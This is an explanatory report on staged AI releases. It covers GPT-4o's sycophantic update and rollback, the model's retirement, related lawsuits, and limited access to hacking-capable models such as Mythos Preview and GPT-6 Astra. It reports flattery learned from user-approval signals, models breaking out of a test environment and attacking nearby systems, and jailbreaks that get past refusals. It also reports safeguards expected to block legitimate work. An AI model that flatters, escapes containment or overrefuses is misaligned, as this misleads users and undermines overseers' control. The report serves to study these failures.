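A made-up example shows how a new signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

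OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. They included fresher data and a change to how the model used memories of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback.

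### The tests before release

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

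OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and one called HH did best. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge how it behaved, a step it called a "vibe check". Some of them thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, some staff recognised the fault before release, but OpenAI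 had no procedure for taking their opinion into account.

OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the users' ratings, and it chose the ratings. It later called this "the wrong call".

### From release to rollback, 24 to 29 April

OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and it gave few details in its release notes about what was different. On Friday Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

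Users complained right away and posted examples of the chatbot calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday to withdraw the update. Late that night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

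The public noticed in a weekend what the A/B test had missed, even though the complaints came from the same kind of people who had approved of HH in the test. One likely reason is that people in an A/B test judge their own conversations one at a time, and someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may simply be pleased. When thousands of people compare screenshots, they can see that the model calls everyone's plan brilliant and that its praise is therefore worthless.

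OpenAI withdrew the update quickly after users complained, but the rollback did not eliminate the sycophancy. The company restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was milder than the withdrawn one. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August.

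### Why approval ratings hid the fault

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

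The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic model and half to a model that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

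Participants also rated sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, and in two experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, which suggests that warning labels may not work well.

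The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of criticism. All participants lived in the United States, and most of the outcomes are what people said they would do. But OpenAI's A/B test recorded actual behaviour, and its result was consistent with the experiments, since more users returned each day with HH.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the model's sycophancy raised its score. Adding participants reduces random error but does not correct this kind of bias. DoCoMo's survey did not have this weakness, because users disliked dropped calls.

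### What OpenAI changed in its release process

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. This was the most important change, because it meant that concerns like those of the expert testers, which OpenAI had overruled in April, could block a release. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its required checks, improve its A/B tests, announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

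In some cases OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release. This is closer to DoCoMo's trial than an A/B test is. A volunteer who knows a model is new can write that it flatters too much, which can't be expressed with a thumbs-up. An alpha phase would be less useful for finding people who come to depend on a chatbot, since this may take months and they may not see it as a problem.

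OpenAI acknowledged that it had not given enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its researchers had already begun to study the question with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But it is a reason not to treat frequent return visits as proof that a product is good for its users.

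### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and its old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

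Users protested within hours. The next day Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was available again to all paying users. He said users would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he also wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

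OpenAI soon limited use of the restored model. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from GPT-4o's users. He said the company was testing a system that could switch a conversation to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, but they might not get it for the conversations in which they most wanted it.

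On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered more control over warmth and tone. That share understates the demand, since people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o after August. If 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 300,000 people. Business customers kept the model inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

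### How users described the loss

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, about 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, mourning an "AI best friend" called Hugh, wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Someone who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said losing it without warning was a heavy blow.

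Many protesters objected to the way OpenAI had acted as much as to the loss itself. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 16 (52%) also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because the group is small. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset.

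Two larger collections show similar results. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27% of posts on the Reddit forum around the switch to GPT-5 complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. Of those 1,332 complaints, 406 (about 30%) involved emotional use of the chatbot. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), posts about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company slightly outnumbered posts about people's own experiences with the model. So *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) probably goes too far when it interprets the movement as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", since some people were grieving but others had lost a tool they had paid for.

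Users reacted the same way to the final retirement. More than 21,000 people signed a petition against it, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026). Others tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o at will because it hosted the model. But users had formed habits and attachments during the 15 months before the first removal, and withdrawing the model did not undo them. The withdrawal itself harmed people who depended on the model. A short trial would have avoided much of this harm, because users would have had less time to become attached and would have known when the trial would end.

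### The lawsuits

Families and former users allege much worse harms. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. In August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive of people in crisis.

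On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in the Japanese corporate incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう.

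By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight US states had also sued it in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These are allegations, and a court would have to decide in each case whether the chatbot contributed to what happened. Not all of the suits concern flattery. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

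It is also hard to tell how much of the harm GPT-4o in particular caused. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The April update cannot explain all of the harm either, because Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks before OpenAI released it.

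### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first figures on how often such conversations occur. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed each of three kinds of warning sign. The last column converts these shares into numbers of users, based on the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week by then.

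| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added together. They also do not measure harm done by ChatGPT, because many people in any large population think about suicide, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. As OpenAI warned, small errors in detection could also change the estimates substantially. If its system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add about 800,000 people to the count.

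OpenAI also compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5. Clinicians judged the models' responses to conversations that the company had chosen because models tend to handle them badly. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion, but the improvement is still large. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests from then on.

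### Harm that users do not report

Unlike a dropped call, excessive agreement gives neither the user nor the company a sign of failure. The user is satisfied, and the company records a thumbs-up and another visit the next day. The harm may fall on someone else, such as a friend who never receives an apology. A user who has come to believe a delusion with a chatbot's encouragement has no reason to report a fault, because they think the chatbot is right.

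OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. It had begun giving its models short safety summaries so that they could take earlier warning signs into account. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. OpenAI therefore could not have learned from ordinary users' ratings whether this safeguard worked.

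A company has to look for this kind of harm deliberately. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when people wrote excitedly to Altman by email and said ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

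OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but it still has a commercial reason to value the measures it wrongly relied on in April. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

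## Release to vetted organisations first: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 developers began to hold models back because of their abilities, rather than because of a flaw like the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its update. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both models were so good at breaking into computers that their developers gave vetted organisations access first. The main aim was now to let defenders repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool, rather than to find faults in the product.

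### Why the aim changed

When DoCoMo's trial users complained of dropped calls, engineers could build more base stations. AI developers have no similar fix for a model's hacking skill, because it comes from the abilities that make the model good at programming. A model that can find flaws in a large program can help the program's owner fix them or a thief exploit them. Developers can train the model to refuse some requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards.

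Most people at risk never use the model, so a label can't protect them. Restricting access can protect, for example, a patient whose hospital runs old software, as long as attackers can't get the model and somebody repairs the software in the meantime. Developers therefore check who the users are and what they want to do, whereas DoCoMo could choose its users by lottery.

The value of a head start depends on how fast programmers repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find *N* serious flaws in the software people rely on, and programmers repair *r* of them a day. After a head start of *T* days, *N* − *rT* flaws remain for the first attacker with a similar model. Finding flaws faster doesn't reduce that number unless programmers also repair them faster.

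### What Mythos Preview could do

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the developers don't know about, and an exploit is a working way to attack through a flaw. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance and had also written many exploits.

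Anthropic described three examples of security flaws that the developers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs use, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

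Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it intended to try them on a less capable Claude Opus model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

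### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and named 12 launch partners, including itself. The other 11 were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also let in more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already had access to the model for several weeks.

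Participants were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

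Amazon Web Services offered the model to approved customers as a "gated research preview", according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Unlike ChatGPT's research preview in 2022, this one limited who could use the model.

The choice of partners made sense, since a fix to Windows or Linux also protects users outside Glasswing. But it favoured companies that already had large security teams. A small hospital had to wait for its suppliers to send a patch, and then install it.

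### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

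Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities, but it isn't conclusive, because the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may not have searched both equally hard.

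Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Their fix rate was probably higher than in the open-source scan, because they could repair their own code without asking anyone. Anthropic offered some evidence for this from another product, Claude Opus 4.7, whose business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they owned the software.

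### The open-source scan

Working separately from its partners, Anthropic had spent a few months scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then checked some of the 6,202 by hand.

| Stage of the open-source scan, by 22 May | Number |
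|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Of the model's findings that were assessed, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had rated them. If the 62.4% figure holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 530 in the table include 175 whose severity only the model had judged, because some maintainers asked to see reports without waiting for a human check. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

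Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. The software industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also patch without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed fixes. And many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with a large number of worthless AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

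Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. That average probably covers only bugs that had already been patched, which would leave out the slowest ones. A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

### Schneier's objections

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticised Project Glasswing on 8 June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move". He wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details. He also thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

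Schneier's first complaint is the weakest, and he gave no evidence for it. A reader pointed out under the post that nobody could settle the question without the data Schneier wanted. The outside evidence available by then favoured Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks, and the security company XBOW considered it significantly better than every existing model at attacking websites. But the disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Anthropic itself wrote that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

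Anthropic's May update had already answered part of the other two complaints. It explained why patching was slow, and said that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. For many flaws it also published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Once the full report is published, anyone can compute its hash and check that Anthropic wrote the report beforehand and hasn't changed it since. Outsiders can eventually verify the claims this way, but Schneier was right that readers couldn't yet check the totals in June. Anthropic had a good reason for withholding the details they would have needed.

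The same readers misread some of the public figures. One contrasted "23,019 whispers" with "75 patches", but the 23,019 flaws were of every severity, while the patches were only for serious ones. Comparing the 75 patches with the roughly 3,900 serious flaws is fairer, though the ratio is still poor.

### The expansion in June, and vetted access since

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said the new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

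Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. It had admitted about 200. But each added organisation is another way for access to leak. If each had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. People without permission reportedly did gain access to Mythos Preview.

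In October Anthropic replaced the partnership with a larger programme that security teams could apply to join. It had three access tiers, and existing Glasswing members moved into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the newest version of the restricted model is still available only to vetted organisations. By default, these organisations must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. The price has fallen by about two thirds since the preview, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

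The restriction now works differently. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. In April, an attacker who wanted the model's hacking skill had to get into an approved organisation's account, but now a good enough jailbreak of the public version might work.

### The delay to GPT-6 Astra, and the "Critical" rating

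OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two ratings for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI had rated its earlier flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, SiliconANGLE reported.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first model to which it gave this rating. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

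In one test, Astra scored 100% at writing exploits for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two zero-days that were not part of the test. Human experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser, and it produced an exploit that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web page file.

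Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39% of the company's Hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. This was partly because of an accident the company had disclosed in July, in which some of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and restarted the largest of the paused runs only on 28 August.

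The delay produced measurable changes. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's collection for hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face accident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computers in 56% of runs when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But 8.5% of the jailbreaks got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate programs that look for misuse and on stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

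Sam Altman had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos Preview, but OpenAI later restricted Astra for much the same reason, although it held back less. Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ability to write ordinary software. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely and limit its advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's approach gives more people the benefits, but it relies more on safeguards because every user gets a model that is capable of advanced hacking.

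### One day between the first users and the next

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying customers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. 9to5Mac noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in a similar order.

The next stage began on 4 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, were getting the model. The head of OpenAI's coding tool wrote the same day that the rollout had also reached the cheaper Plus plan. Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026) reported that OpenAI began to offer GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October, between four and eight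 weeks after the launch.

A one-day lead is too short for patching, since Anthropic's figure for a serious open-source bug was two weeks, counted from when it is reported. The organisations admitted on 3 September got a useful lead only in the functions that OpenAI continued to withhold afterwards.

Even so, the wait annoyed customers, many of whom could not find the model OpenAI had announced in their accounts. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* described frustration among Plus and Pro subscribers. As compensation, OpenAI offered paying users an extra reset of their usage limit for each day they went without Astra.

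Plus subscribers then found they could use the model in ChatGPT's coding tool and its agent for long tasks, but not in the ordinary chat window. Pro subscribers could use it there, up to 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. Notebookcheck reported these details in *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. It also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the rollout was also slow because Astra was a very large model and computing capacity was short. DoCoMo's caution in 2001 was likewise due partly to a shortage of handsets. Outsiders can't tell how long either company would have waited if supply had been plentiful.

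### The functions OpenAI held back

OpenAI had reorganised Daybreak in August, before Astra existed as a product. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described two tiers. Daybreak Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate programs that block hacking requests, and Daybreak Red members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for exploit testing and advanced research. OpenAI also let security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into products for their customers.

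In tests on advanced hacking requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the outer filters made little difference for these requests, presumably because the model's training still made it refuse. A defender who needed a working exploit to prove that a flaw was dangerous would have got little help from Blue.

For Astra, OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. Everyone else got a model that OpenAI expected to be overcautious. The company warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, even tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users might have to approve a flagged action before the model continued, while a task sent by other software would stop.

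OpenAI admitted that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. These organisations are among the defenders the programme was meant to help. An AI company cannot tell from a single request whether someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software works for the bank. Checking identities in advance helps, but it takes staff and time, and small organisations are the least likely to apply.

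### The December test

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network that Mythos Preview had been the first to defeat in April as small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger protections, and its designers had not planted a way in.

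OpenAI's models broke into it anyway. The figures are in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took five hours and 18 minutes. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last a lot longer. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

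The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. All the runs were also on one network. Even on that network, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

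The result still matters because it measures what an attacker who got past the safeguards could do with the model for less than the price of a phone. But it appeared 89 days after Astra's launch, when OpenAI had already opened GPT-6 to every ChatGPT user. Defenders who waited for an independent public measurement before acting would have missed the entire limited-access period.

### How long the head start lasted

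The defenders' lead had no single end date. Other companies caught up gradually, and more organisations gained access as they did.

| Event | Date | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model completes one of the institute's simulated attacks | By early May | About four weeks |
| Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | 2 June | 56 days |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 149 days |
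| Anthropic opens its three-tier programme | 6 October | 182 days |
| Many companies have models like Mythos, by Anthropic's forecast of 2 June | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the model that caught up in the spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's attacks, and that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Mythos Preview was still ahead because it had completed both attacks, but Anthropic's lead on this measure was already small after a month. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the public.

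Safeguards affect when the defenders' lead ended, because criminals gain most from a model they can run without them, which means one with open weights. If open models trail the best by six months to a year, as the earlier estimate suggests, one comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. On that estimate, defenders had at least six months, plus the few weeks before the announcement when partners were already using the model.

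At the repair rate Anthropic reported in May, six months would have been far too little time to patch the flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 serious open-source flaws, or about 1.7 a day even if they did all of that work in the 45 days since the announcement. At that rate, they would have patched about 250 of the nearly 3,900 flaws, or 6%, in the 149 days to Astra's release.

They almost certainly did better than that, because the 90-day deadlines had not yet expired in May and repairs sped up later in the year. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that programmers had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel alone in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The safety of the hospitals and water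 companies that run the software depends on how many of those fixes reached them, which these figures do not measure.

### What attackers did, and what neither release explains

For most of the year, the feared wave of attacks did not come. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the beginning of November, Horne's agency still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

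Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is compatible with the earlier statement if victims reported the autumn's attacks late, or if the earlier statement referred only to the newly discovered flaws.

The NCSC's description of the attacks suggests that Astra, which also came out in September, was not behind them. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and finding one such as an exposed password doesn't require a Critical model. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

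Some doubt remains because the resold access could in principle include models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only those companies could trace it. But there is no public evidence that Astra or Mythos Preview caused the rise, and the matching dates are weak evidence because open models were improving in the same months.

It is just as hard to credit Project Glasswing with the quiet summer. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, or may not have needed zero-days while old weaknesses still worked. Anthropic was also not responsible for all of the record number of patches, since companies were searching their code with models that anyone could buy. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are a clearer case, because Mythos Preview found them and the software's maintainers fixed them, but nobody can say how many attacks those repairs prevented.

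Anthropic could publish the full reports behind its hashes once users have installed the patches. Security firms could then search their records for attacks on the same flaws and see how often a patch came before the first attack.

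## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The withdrawal is the closest AI equivalent of a product recall. OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update voluntarily, but Anthropic acted under a government order and denied that the fault was serious enough to justify it.

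### One model with two levels of safeguards

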